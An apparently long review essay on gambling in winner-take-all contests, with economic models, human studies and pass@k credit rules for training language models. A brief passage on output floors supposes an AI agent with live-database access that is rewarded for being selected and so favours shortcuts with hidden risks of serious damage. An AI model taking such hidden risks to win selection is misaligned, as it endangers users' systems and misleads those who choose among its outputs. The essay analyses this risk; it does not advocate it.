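Seel and Strack analyze a contest between two entrants with different starting amounts. In equilibrium, the one behind gambles until it either reaches the leader's starting amount or goes broke. If it catches up, it then gambles exactly as the leader does. With fair odds and starting amounts of 1 and 0.5, the trailing entrant goes broke before catching up half the time. It wins a quarter of the contests, the same chance it would have if it kept its 0.5 and the leader's strategy stayed the same. But if the trailing entrant never gambled,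 the leader could win by not gambling either.

When rivals can see each other's scores, the leader may stop taking risks once far enough ahead. Seel and Strack describe a model by Anderson and Cabral in which two players continuously choose between a risky and a safe strategy. Both choose the risky one until the gap between their scores passes a threshold, and then the leader switches to the safe one.

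### Whether gambling replaces effort

A prize is also supposed to make people work, but it may fail to do so if entrants can gamble instead. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) studies contestants who choose both their effort and how much their output varies, and finds that they take excessive risk and exert little effort.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, explain the mechanism for two equally able players who observe each other's risk before choosing their effort. Both end up working equally hard, so each wins half the time at any level of risk. When luck has more influence on the outcome, a little extra work is less likely to change who wins. Both players then work less for the same chance of winning.

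For instance, suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, effort a costs a²/2, and each player's output equals its effort plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Equilibrium effort is 100/(2σ√π), or about 28.2/σ. If both players raise σ from 10 to 40, effort falls from 2.8 to 0.7, and each player's expected payoff rises from 46.0 to 49.8. If only one raises σ to 40, both still cut their effort to about 1.0 and each can expect 49.5, so neither needs the other's cooperation. With no limit on σ, the players can bring effort as close to zero as they like.

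Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to the player with the most moderate output. A player with very good or very bad luck would then lose, so this rule can sustain low risk and high effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto find that strong overconfidence can also keep risk low. Each player believes it is ahead and avoids risk as a leader would, which may raise effort.

Kim and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, entrants choose their effort and may add any noise that averages zero, provided that output never falls below zero. Giving the whole prize to first place produces at least as much expected effort as any other division of the prize. They prove this for effort costs that are convex (each extra unit costs more than the last), concave (each costs less), or switch once between the two.

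The convex case follows from the gambling equilibrium. Let the prize be 1 and let effort x cost c(x). Once everyone has chosen effort x, the contest is Seel and Strack's with a starting amount of x, so an output of y wins with probability y/(nx). An entrant who works slightly harder therefore raises its chance of winning by 1/(nx) for each unit of effort. Setting this equal to the extra cost gives

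x c′(x) = 1/n.

With eight entrants and a cost of x², effort is 0.25. This does not depend on how the prize is divided, because entrants respond to different prizes by changing their gambles instead of their effort. When costs are convex, winner-take-all therefore only ties with other divisions for the most effort. It still produces a higher expected best result because it makes the outputs more spread out.

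Gambling can even increase effort. Without it, contestants must vary their effort at random, because a rival could narrowly outdo any predictable level. When costs are convex, this uneven effort costs more than steady effort with the same average. Gambling on the output keeps results unpredictable while effort stays steady, but contestants keep part of the saving as profit. If effort x costs x², gambling raises average effort from 0.222 to 0.25 with eight contestants but lowers it from 0.667 to 0.5 with two. At this cost, it raises effort only in fields of six or more.

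### What separates the two results

The main difference is the floor under output. In an earlier version of their paper, Kim and colleagues let the organiser choose the lowest permitted output, L, and show that effort satisfies

(x − L) c′(x) = 1/n.

With eight entrants and a cost of x², the floor has a dramatic effect.

| Lowest permitted output | Effort |
|---|---|
| 0.177 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 0.250 |
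| −1 | 0.059 |
| −10 | 0.006 |

When the floor is zero, entrants can gamble only with what their effort has produced, so working harder lets them take larger risks. As the floor falls, even an idle entrant can balance a large possible gain against a large possible loss, and effort shrinks towards zero, as in Hvide's model. Raising the floor to 0.177 increases effort to 0.354, the most that contestants would accept before their expected profit disappeared.

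The floor also matters for attempts that can do damage. Suppose seven rivals will each score a sure 60, and an eighth entrant finds a shortcut that scores 80.2 with probability 0.99 and otherwise causes a disaster that scores −1,940. The shortcut's average is also 60, but it wins 99% of the time. If scores could not fall below zero, a shortcut with the same average that scored 80.2 when it won could win at most about 75% of the time. An AI agent that writes code in a disposable copy of a project has such a floor. One with access to a live database may not, and a reward for being selected would then favour hidden risks of serious damage.

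In Hvide's model and the main model of Kim and colleagues, entrants can make their results more variable at no cost. Kim and colleagues point out that if extra variability is costly and effort costs are convex, winner-take-all produces the least effort, and equal prizes for everyone but the last produce the most. If reducing variability is what costs money, as when a manufacturer pays to reduce errors, winner-take-all becomes strictly best.

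Both results also require that entrants can choose how much risk they take. If they can't, the best way to divide the prize money depends on the distribution of the random shocks. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize maximises total effort when extreme shocks are rare, but that sharing the prize produces more effort when they are common, as in the sales of creative products.

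## Evidence that people gamble for the top rank

Models of winner-take-all contests assume that entrants work out which risks give them the best chance of winning. Results alone rarely show whether people do this, because a poor result can come from a gamble, a lack of effort or bad luck, and some people gamble even without a rival. The most useful studies therefore measure risk-taking separately from results, or compare contestants with people who face the same gamble alone.

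### Funds that trail at mid-year

Mutual funds compete in something like an annual tournament. Investors put much of their new money into the funds with the best recent returns, but they don't leave the worst funds at the same rate. Since fees grow with the size of a fund, a manager who is behind in June has more to gain from a strong second half than to lose from a weak one.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers respond to this incentive, using 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns in the rest of the year more than funds that were winning. An article in strategy+business, a management magazine, describes a simple form of the test, which counts how many funds in each group changed their risk by more than the median fund. The pattern appeared over 12 years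 of data and was much stronger in the last few.

The result matches the advice that contest theorists give to entrants in a weak position, but it depends on how researchers measure risk. They can't observe a manager's intentions, so they have to estimate volatility from returns, and half a year contains only six monthly returns. If returns are independent and normally distributed, a volatility estimate from six monthly returns has a standard error of about 31% of the true value, compared with about 6% for an estimate from 125 daily returns.

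In 2001 Busse repeated the test with daily returns and found no sign that losing funds raised their risk more than winning ones. Busse attributed the earlier result to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to carry over into the next. A correlation of 0.2 between adjacent days makes monthly volatility about 18% higher than it would be with no correlation, even if the daily moves are the same size. A change in carry-over that differed between losers and winners could therefore look like a change in risk-taking.

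Busse's objection removes much of the evidence that managers act on their incentive to gamble, though they still have that incentive. Even a real rise in a fund's volatility would not prove that its manager chose to gamble, because the stocks it already held may have become more volatile.

### Weightlifters' announcements

Weightlifting avoids this problem because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. The announcement records the risk, and the lift records the result.

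In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and their final score adds the best successful attempt at each. Lifters succeed in about 73% of their first attempts at the snatch, the first of the two lifts, but in only 40% of their third. Because failure is common, ranks change a good deal during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

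Lifters announced the lightest weights when they were in first place. Announced weights rose steadily from first place to sixth and then fell, and below about seventeenth place they were no different from those in first. According to the estimates that best allow for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, a lifter in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than the same lifter would have in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler comparison gives a difference of 0.9 kg, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

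The prizes help explain the pattern. Only the top three win medals, and the winner gets most of the fame and sponsorship. The two largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth. A lifter in third place risks losing a medal that one in fourth is still trying to win. Lifters far down the ranking are unlikely to get close to a medal by attempting a heavier weight.

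Lifters also attempted about 1.2 kg more than usual when the athlete just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and about 1.2 kg less when the gaps were reversed.

Leaders were also more likely to fail at a given weight. A lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same lifter in first. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that leaders perform worse under pressure. Success rates were lower at the more prestigious competitions, and allowing for tiredness barely changed the result.

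This second finding shows that inferring risk from results can mislead. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the heavier weight that a lifter attempts in sixth place reduces it by only about 2 points. Overall, the lifter is still more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. A researcher who saw only the failures would conclude that leaders gamble more, even though they choose lighter weights.

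The study's main weakness is that Genakos and Pagliero do not calculate whether lifters gave up anything on average by attempting more weight. A heavier attempt is less likely to succeed but earns a higher score if it does, so it is not always a worse bet. Their evidence shows that rank affects risk, but not that the risks were excessive.

### Gambles that lose on average

In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately make a gamble unfavourable. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, ran a version of Seel and Strack's model with 240 students in Maastricht. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second. They could stop it at any time, and it stopped automatically at zero or after 90 seconds. In the contest, the student in each pair with the higher final number won a prize worth €1.50.

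Embrey and colleagues gave different groups a 49.6%, 47% or 33.75% chance that the number would rise at each step, so it was always more likely to fall. The corresponding chances of doubling the starting number before hitting zero were 44%, 14% and 0.004%.

Every student also played alone under the same rules, except that a final number of x gave an x-in-30 chance of the prize, up to certainty at 30. Stopping immediately gave a 50% chance of winning. Gambling could only lower that chance, whereas in the contest it could raise a student's chance of winning.

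The table gives the results for the last five rounds of each part. A student gambled if they let the number move at all.

| Chance of a rise | Gambled, contest | Gambled, alone | Predicted average, contest | Actual average, contest | Actual average, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 |
| 33.75% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 |

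The students accepted gambles that lose on average. As Seel and Strack's model predicts, the losses were largest at the intermediate odds, where contestants lost an average of 14% of the starting number, compared with a predicted 9%. At the other two odds, the average losses were close to the predictions. Individual results fitted the model less well. More students than predicted stopped immediately or went broke, and some held out for higher numbers than the model allows.

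The solo rounds in Embrey and colleagues' experiment weaken what would otherwise look like good evidence that the prize caused the gambling. Students playing alone should never have gambled, yet they did so about as often as in the contest and ended with slightly lower averages. At the intermediate odds, gambling cut their average chance of winning from 50% to about 42%.

Some behaviour at the intermediate odds did depend on the contest. Students were more likely to stop at once if their last opponent had done so, and less likely if that opponent had finished above 15. Their results also tended towards small gains and occasional large losses, which suits someone trying to narrowly beat a rival. This tendency did not appear when they played alone. At the worst odds, the contest seems to have discouraged gambling. Embrey and colleagues, who chose their explanation after seeing the data, suggest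 that students enjoyed gambling for a while and reasoned short-sightedly about their opponents.

The experiment may understate what happens in larger contests, where Seel and Strack's model predicts much greater losses. Embrey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy in which subjects took more risk as the tournament became more competitive, even though the best strategy was to take none. The stakes in Maastricht were low, and students who stopped early had nothing to do until the round ended.

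### Paying for effort and for spread

The students in Maastricht could choose only how long to gamble. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) let 237 subjects in Copenhagen choose both effort and risk. They competed in groups of three, and each subject's score was their effort plus a random number between −50 and 50. They could pay to raise their effort, to widen the range of the random number, or both. Raising either by x cost x²/20 Danish crowns, so widening the range by 10 in each direction cost 5 crowns.

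Paying for a wider spread of possible scores did not change a subject's average score, so it was worthwhile only if the prizes rewarded extreme results. Andersson and colleagues divided 360 crowns in prize money in four ways and had every group play all four contests, in varying orders. Their predictions assumed that players care only about their own average earnings.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted spread | Actual spread |
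|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

As predicted, subjects bought more spread in the winner-take-all contest than in any of the other three, and each difference was statistically significant. But they also bought spread in the other contests, where it wasted money. The winner-take-all figure was only about 1.3 higher than the average of the other three, compared with a predicted difference of 10. Some of the spread in the other contests was probably error, because subjects could not choose less than zero, so any mistake raised the average.

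Subjects also seem to have bought spread more deliberately in the winner-take-all contest than in the other three. In those three, subjects bought less spread as they gained practice, and those who did better on a test of careful reasoning bought less than those who did worse. Neither pattern appeared in the winner-take-all contest.

Effort was far below the prediction in the winner-take-all contest, and no higher than in the contest with equal prizes for first and second. The subjects who worked hardest also tended to buy the most spread (the correlation was 0.29), which is some evidence against the explanation that gambling replaced work, as in Hvide's model. Andersson and colleagues point out that they ran no version without the option to buy spread, so they cannot tell whether that option reduced effort.

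They also describe an experiment by Nieken that comes closer to Hvide's model. Pairs of subjects first chose high or low variance and then chose their effort. Subjects worked less after choosing high variance, as Hvide predicted, but about half were still choosing low variance after 27 rounds.

### More rivals in software contests

The experiments measure how much risk contestants take, but a sponsor who keeps only the best entry needs to know what happens to the quality of that entry. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) provides the closest human analogue to best-of-n. It studies TopCoder, a company that gets software for its clients by running contests among independent programmers.

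Boudreau and colleagues used data from TopCoder's regular programming competitions between 2001 and 2007, in which elite programmers solved set problems in 75 minutes. Automatic tests checked each program, and programmers earned more points for finishing a correct one sooner. TopCoder divided entrants into rooms of up to 20, and programmers competed mainly against others in their room. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, across 9,661 contests on 645 problems. Room sizes varied partly because some people registered but did not appear. Registrants did not know the problem or their rivals in advance, so these absences were close to random.

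Adding a rival has two opposite effects on the best score. Each programmer has a smaller chance of winning and so may try less hard, but there is one more attempt that might turn out very well. The Air Force in Nelson's account was paying for the second effect, which Boudreau and colleagues expected to matter more when nobody knew which approach would work.

They measured this uncertainty by whether a problem drew on one field, such as geometry, or on several. Problems in one field usually have a standard method. In one such problem, programmers had to work out how many playing cards they could stack to reach a given distance over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 programmers who opened it solved it.

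The table gives the estimated change in points for each additional rival, after allowing for the skill of the programmers in the room. The average score was about 283.

| Problems | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 to 20 programmers lowered the average score by about 23 points, or 8%, while the best score hardly changed. The extra rivals made even the best entry worse on problems in one field, but on harder problems in several fields the best entry improved by about 11 points, although the typical entry still got worse. The effect on the best score differs by a statistically significant amount between the two kinds of problem, but the standard errors suggest that the gain on the harder problems could be zero.

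Boudreau and colleagues attribute the fall in typical scores to lower effort, which they did not observe directly. Gambling could also lower the average while protecting the best score. If programmers had responded to rivals mainly by gambling, high scores should have held up better than middling ones, but each extra rival lowered the 90th-percentile score by 9.4 points and the median by only 1.7. That fits lower effort better than gambling, although weak scores had less room to fall because they could not go below zero.

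The contests differ from best-of-n in other ways. About two-thirds offered no cash prize, and programmers also cared about their ratings, which rewarded a good result even if they did not win. Professional designers wrote the problems for the competitions, so no client was waiting to use the winning program. Because 99% of the rooms had 15 to 20 programmers, the results provide little evidence about going from one attempt to two or from two to eight.

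### Where the studies agree

The studies show that people adjust their risks to the prize, but less than the models predict. Being just short of a medal led weightlifters to attempt heavier lifts, and a prize for first place alone led subjects in Copenhagen to buy slightly more spread. People also accept gambles that lose on average, but students did so just as readily with no rival, so changing the prize may not stop contestants from gambling badly. Effects of effort and luck are also easy to mistake for gambling, and the evidence on fund managers may not hold up under a better measure of risk.

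All these contestants were competing for money, a medal or a rating, which gave them a reason to care about their rank, so the studies cannot show that an AI attempt has any such motive. A copy of a model would need to have acquired it, most plausibly from training that rewarded being selected. The loss of effort in larger rooms may not carry over either, because TopCoder's programmers could see a list of their rivals while they worked. A copy that does not know how many others are running cannot reduce its effort in response to them.

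## When contestants gamble more than the sponsor wants

A sponsor who keeps only the best result also wants some gambling, so evidence that contestants take risks does not show that they take too many. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare the risks contestants take with the risks a sponsor would want. In their model, two firms each choose a research project for the same problem, and the results have values x₁ and x₂. Society uses only the better result, so it gains max(x₁, x₂) minus the cost of both projects. The firm with the better result receives that result's full value and the other receives nothing, much as a patent goes to only one inventor.

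This payment looks fair, because the winner receives exactly what its result is worth. It still gives the firms the wrong incentives.

### What the winner is paid for

The better of two results can be written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

Firm 1 cannot affect x₂, so its choice of project matters to society only through the second term, its marginal contribution. But when firm 1 wins, it receives all of x₁, including the x₂ that its rival would have supplied anyway. If the rival's result is worth 60 and firm 1's is worth 61, society gains 1 from firm 1's work, but firm 1 receives 61.

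Let f be the density of the rival's results, meaning how likely they are to fall near each value. A firm with a result of y is overpaid on average by

H(y) = ∫₀^y x f(x) dx.

If this curve bends upwards, a mean-preserving spread raises the average overpayment, so the firm gains more from the spread than society does. The slope of H at x is x f(x), which rises as long as

1 + x f′(x)/f(x) > 0.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the firms choose riskier projects than society would want, provided that high results do not become rare too quickly. A uniform distribution satisfies this condition everywhere, an exponential one only below its average, and a Pareto distribution nowhere. The proof therefore does not cover the long-tailed cases in which extra attempts are worth most to a sponsor.

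More rivals make the condition easier to meet, because f then describes the best rival's result. If rivals' results are exponentially distributed, the condition holds up to their average with one rival and up to about 2.4 times their average with seven.

### Three ways to pay

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the finding with a rival whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can choose the same range or spread its results evenly between 3 and 6, which leaves its average at 4.5.

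With the narrow range, firm 1's marginal contribution averages 0.167. With the wide range, a third of its results are sure to lose and contribute nothing. Another third land between 4 and 5 and contribute 0.167 on average, as before, and the remaining third beat the rival by an average of 1. Firm 1's marginal contribution rises to (0 + 0.167 + 1)/3 = 0.389, so the sponsor gains 0.222.

The table shows how much firm 1 gains from the wide range under three payment rules, when all its rivals keep the narrow one. The first row is also the sponsor's gain.

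| Payment to the winner | Two contestants | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Full value of its result | 0.278 | 0.778 | 1.426 |
| Fixed prize of 5 | 0 | 0.556 | 1.250 |

With two contestants and full payment, firm 1 gains 0.056 more from the wide range than the sponsor does, and its rival loses 0.056. If the wide range cost an extra 0.25, firm 1 would still choose it, and the sponsor would be 0.028 worse off.

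With two contestants, a fixed prize gives firm 1 no reason to gamble, since it wins half the time with either range. It would not pay even 0.01 for the wide range. With three contestants, the wide range raises its chance of winning from 1/3 to 4/9, and it would pay up to two and a half times what the change is worth to the sponsor. With eight, it would pay more than six times the change's value to the sponsor.

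Paying the full value also makes firms spend too much on quality. Suppose firm 1 could raise all its results by 0.01. The sponsor would gain only about 0.005, because firm 1 wins half the time. Firm 1 would gain about 0.05, because it would also win some contests it would have narrowly lost, each paying about 4.5. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms choose projects with a higher average result, and a higher cost, than would be best for society.

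### Projects that are too much alike

Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competing firms choose projects that are too highly correlated. A firm that moves away from its rival's approach makes the rival more likely to succeed when the firm fails, which benefits society but not the firm.

Suppose a solution is worth 100 and the rival uses a popular approach that works 40% of the time. Firm 1 can copy that approach, so that both firms succeed or fail together and split the 100 if they succeed. Or it can try an independent approach that works 20% of the time. Copying adds nothing for the sponsor, while the independent approach adds an average of 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12. But firm 1 earns an average of 20 from copying and only 16 from the independent approach, so it copies. It would choose the independent approach only if that worked more than 25% of the time.

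This fits the finding that contests with few winners reward entrants for being different. Firm 1 has a reason to differ from its rival, but a weaker one than the sponsor would like. For projects that either succeed or fail, Dasgupta and Maskin's result holds even if the winner receives only part of the social benefit.

They were trying to explain why scientists so often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries "multiples". They point out that multiples alone do not prove waste, because a sponsor who runs parallel projects should expect some duplicate successes, but they tentatively conclude that there are too many multiples.

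Duplication can also leave a sponsor with too few long shots. The table shows how eight entrants in the running example would split between the safe 60 and the long shot at 100 if each chose its own approach and tied winners shared the payment.

| Payment to the winner | Long shots | Safe attempts | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize | 0 | 8 | 60.0 |
| Full value of its result | 3 | 5 | 70.8 |
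| Marginal contribution | 7 | 1 | 80.9 |

Only the marginal-contribution rule produces the batch the sponsor would have chosen. Under the full-value rule, a fourth entrant has no reason to switch to the long shot, because staying safe earns it 8.7 on average and the long shot earns 8.6. Yet its safe result is worth nothing to the sponsor, who already has four others like it. Under the marginal-contribution rule, a duplicate safe attempt earns nothing, so the entrant switches.

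Rivalry can therefore lead contestants to gamble too much or too little. Both happen because the sponsor pays them for something other than their effect on the best result.

### Credit when one model makes every attempt

A developer who trains a model on groups of attempts faces the same choice when deciding how to credit each response. The credit corresponds to the firm's payment and determines how strongly training reinforces the response.

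Suppose a policy π produces k responses y₁, …, y_k with scores r₁, …, r_k, and the developer wants to raise the expected best score. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters, is

E[max(r₁, …, r_k) × Σᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)].

Here ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction that makes response yᵢ more likely. This formula credits every response with the group's best score.

Now let Wᵢ be the best score among the other responses, and split the maximum as Dasgupta and Maskin do:

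max(r₁, …, r_k) = Wᵢ + max(rᵢ − Wᵢ, 0).

Wᵢ does not depend on yᵢ. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1, so ∇log π(yᵢ) averages zero, and so does its product with Wᵢ. The gradient is therefore also

E[Σᵢ max(rᵢ − Wᵢ, 0) × ∇log π(yᵢ)].

Each response's credit is now its marginal contribution. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from this form.

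The derivation also shows what is wrong with the two simpler rules. Crediting every response in a group with the group's best score is correct on average, but it makes learning noisy and slow because the undeserved credit given to poor responses cancels out only over many groups. Crediting only the winner with its full score is wrong even on average, because that credit includes Wᵢ, and whether a response receives Wᵢ depends on the response itself.

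In the running example with eight copies, marginal-contribution credit leads to the best shared policy, under which each copy takes the long shot with probability 0.71 and the expected best result is 76.1. If the winner instead gets its full score, and tied copies split it, the two approaches earn equal credit when each copy takes the long shot with probability only 0.37, which lowers the expected best result to 70.4.

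Developers often generate more than k responses and average each response's credit over all the groups of k that include it. Suppose k is 2 and a model's four responses score 100, 60, 0 and 0. Each response then belongs to three pairs.

| Score | Group gets the maximum | Winner gets its full score | Marginal contribution | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 60 | 73.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
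| 0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −33.3 |

The last column shows the centred credit that Takashiro and colleagues recommend. It is the average best score of the pairs that include a response minus the average best score of the pairs that leave it out. Because it compares groups of equal size, a response that did worse than a typical replacement gets negative credit, whereas a marginal contribution compares a group with a smaller group and so cannot be negative. The centred credits in each batch add up to zero. Both versions point in the same direction on average, but the centred one usually varies less from batch to batch.

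### Tasks with right and wrong answers

If answers are simply right or wrong, a correct one earns credit only when all the others fail. As *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* explains, the gradient of pass@k for a task with a success rate of w is therefore the ordinary single-attempt gradient multiplied by the familiar weight

k(1 − w)^(k−1).

With k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 for a task that the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Ordinary training gives both a weight of 1. Training for eight attempts therefore puts more weight than usual on tasks that the model solves less than about 26% of the time, and less on the rest.

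This weight moves training effort from easier tasks to harder ones without changing which answers to a given task the training favours. Where scores are graded, the reward rule can also change which approach to a task the training favours, as it did in the running example.

The success rate is unknown in practice, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight from the responses themselves. If c of n responses are correct, their estimate is

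k × C(n−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 16 responses and k = 4, the weight on each correct answer is 3.2 if two are correct and 0.49 if eight are. It is zero if 14 or more are correct, because every group of four then contains at least two correct answers.

### What happened when researchers changed the credit

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with giving every response the group's maximum. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, generating 16 responses to each problem, and tested it on five benchmarks. Their rule did better on all five. The group-maximum rule got worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8, which is consistent with hitchhiking, since a poor response in a larger group is more likely to be grouped with a good one.

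The models also tended to do best with the number of attempts they had trained for. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, for instance, the model trained with k = 1 had the best single-attempt results, and the model trained with k = 8 had the best results with eight attempts. The main patterns held for a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues recommend generating at least 2k responses per problem, because k responses form only one possible group, which makes a correct answer's weight either k or zero.

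*The Best of N Worlds* tests more credit rules, this time on programming tasks where the score is the share of tests a program passes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 2,490 problems, with eight responses to each. The table gives averages over their five benchmarks.

| Credit rule | One attempt | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.4% | 47.9% |
| Winner only, its score minus the group average | 20.6% | 47.4% |
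| Winner only, its score minus the second best | 21.0% | 44.9% |
| Marginal contribution, averaged over smaller groups | 22.3% | 41.8% |
| Centred and rescaled credit | 22.7% | 49.1% |
| Similar credit, corrected for outdated responses | 22.4% | 51.5% |

The correction in the last row is needed because a developer often uses one batch of responses for several updates, and by the later updates the model has changed since it produced those responses.

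Every rule improved the single attempt, but the uncentred marginal contribution made the best of 128 worse than before training, even though in theory it raises the best score on average. The centred version, which has the same aim, did better on the best of 128 on all five benchmarks. A rule that is right on average can evidently still fail if the credit it assigns is too noisy to learn from.

Takashiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion on mathematics. In a 3-billion-parameter model, centring the credit reduced a measure of the gradient's variance by 77.4% by the end of training. It also raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 2.4% in that model and by 5.2% in a 7-billion-parameter one. At very small numbers of attempts, the standard method GRPO remained competitive. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the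 group's standard deviation.

### The cost to a single attempt

Ordinary training can reduce a model's success rate over many attempts. In *The Best of N Worlds*, GRPO raised a coding model's single-attempt success rate on one benchmark from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered its rate of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training for many attempts can instead lower single-attempt success.

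In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues trained a small mathematics model to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Averaged over five runs, its success rate within eight attempts rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while its single-attempt success rate fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. A sponsor who always runs eight attempts and can recognise a correct answer would prefer the trained model, but one who runs a single attempt would be better off with the original.

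Barakat and colleagues explain that the fall happens because the tasks share one set of parameters, so an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Pass@k training pushes each task in the same direction as ordinary training, but training for eight attempts gives far more weight to the hard tasks. It therefore favors updates that improve those tasks, even when they cause large losses on others.

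Suppose a model solves one task 5% of the time and another 50% of the time. An update raises the first rate to 6% and lowers the second to 45%, so the average single-attempt rate falls by two percentage points. With eight attempts, the success rate on the harder task rises from 33.7% to 39.0%, while the rate on the easier one falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%. The average rises by about 2.5 points, so pass@8 training favours the update.

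To look for this conflict in a real model, Barakat and colleagues took 464 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model usually solved and 86 that it rarely solved. Changes that helped with the rarely solved problems tended to lower average single-attempt success. The overall update still improved single-attempt success when every problem had equal weight, but lowered it when the problems had pass@k weights. They left out problems of medium difficulty and examined only the model's final layer, so the test shows that such a conflict can occur but not how common it is. But in the full training runs, too, the two gradients began to point in opposing directions as single-attempt success fell.

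The size of the cost depends on the method. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, compared several on six mathematics benchmarks. Their own method maximises

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)],

which is close to the average score when β is near zero and approaches the maximum as β grows. The table gives average success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

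| Training method | One attempt | Within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Uncentred pass@k credit | 16.7% | 36.6% |
| Two other pass@k methods | 20.4% and 20.9% | 42.3% and 41.2% |
| Risk-seeking | 21.3% | 42.0% |

The uncentred method again did badly. Jiang and colleagues blame its lack of negative credit, which made the model's responses lose variety quickly. The two other pass@k methods gained about four points or more over GRPO within 32 attempts and lost one point or less on the first. The risk-seeking method lost almost nothing on the first attempt. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems, it beat GRPO by 2.0 points with one attempt and 3.0 within 32.

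*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further. It proposes training on the logarithm of the success rate, and shows that

log w = −[(1 − w) + (1 − w)²/2 + (1 − w)³/3 + …].

Each (1 − w)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so this objective combines pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k. In practice, the developer keeps as many terms as the number of responses allows. The method did at least as well as GRPO in every setting the researchers tested, and on mathematics it used repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently.

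The trade-off may vary so much because the objectives differ in how much weight they give to easy and hard tasks. Only the ratios between weights in the same row matter, because a developer can scale the whole row with the learning rate.

| Objective | Task solved 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
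| Risk-seeking, β = 2 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Log of success rate, eight terms | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Pass@8 gives the hardest of these tasks about 90 times the weight of the middle one, and gives almost none to the easiest. That is right for a sponsor who will always run eight independent attempts, but it does little to stop the model from getting worse at tasks it usually solves. The last two objectives give hard tasks only about three times the weight of the middle one, which suits a sponsor who sometimes runs one attempt and sometimes many. Barakat and colleagues say the single attempt matters because a sponsor may be short of time or money, or have no reliable way to check the answers.

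### Team member or rival

An AI attempt works like a team member's if training credited it for its effect on the group's best result. The credit can be the attempt's marginal contribution, alone or plus an amount that its own response cannot change. The group's maximum score also qualifies, since it equals the marginal contribution plus the best of the other scores. Whatever the formula, a better response must raise the credit, on average, by as much as it raises the best result. A model trained this way will include long shots when they help the group, even if each one usually fails.

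Attempts compete with one another if their credit depends on their rank. For example, a developer might keep the top-scoring response from each group and train the model to imitate it, giving every winner equal weight, which makes the prize fixed. Like the contestants in the running example, the model would learn to play safe in groups of eight and take the long shot in groups of 35, even if a successful long shot were worth only 61. The expected best of the 35 would then be 59.5, slightly less than the sponsor could get from one safe attempt.

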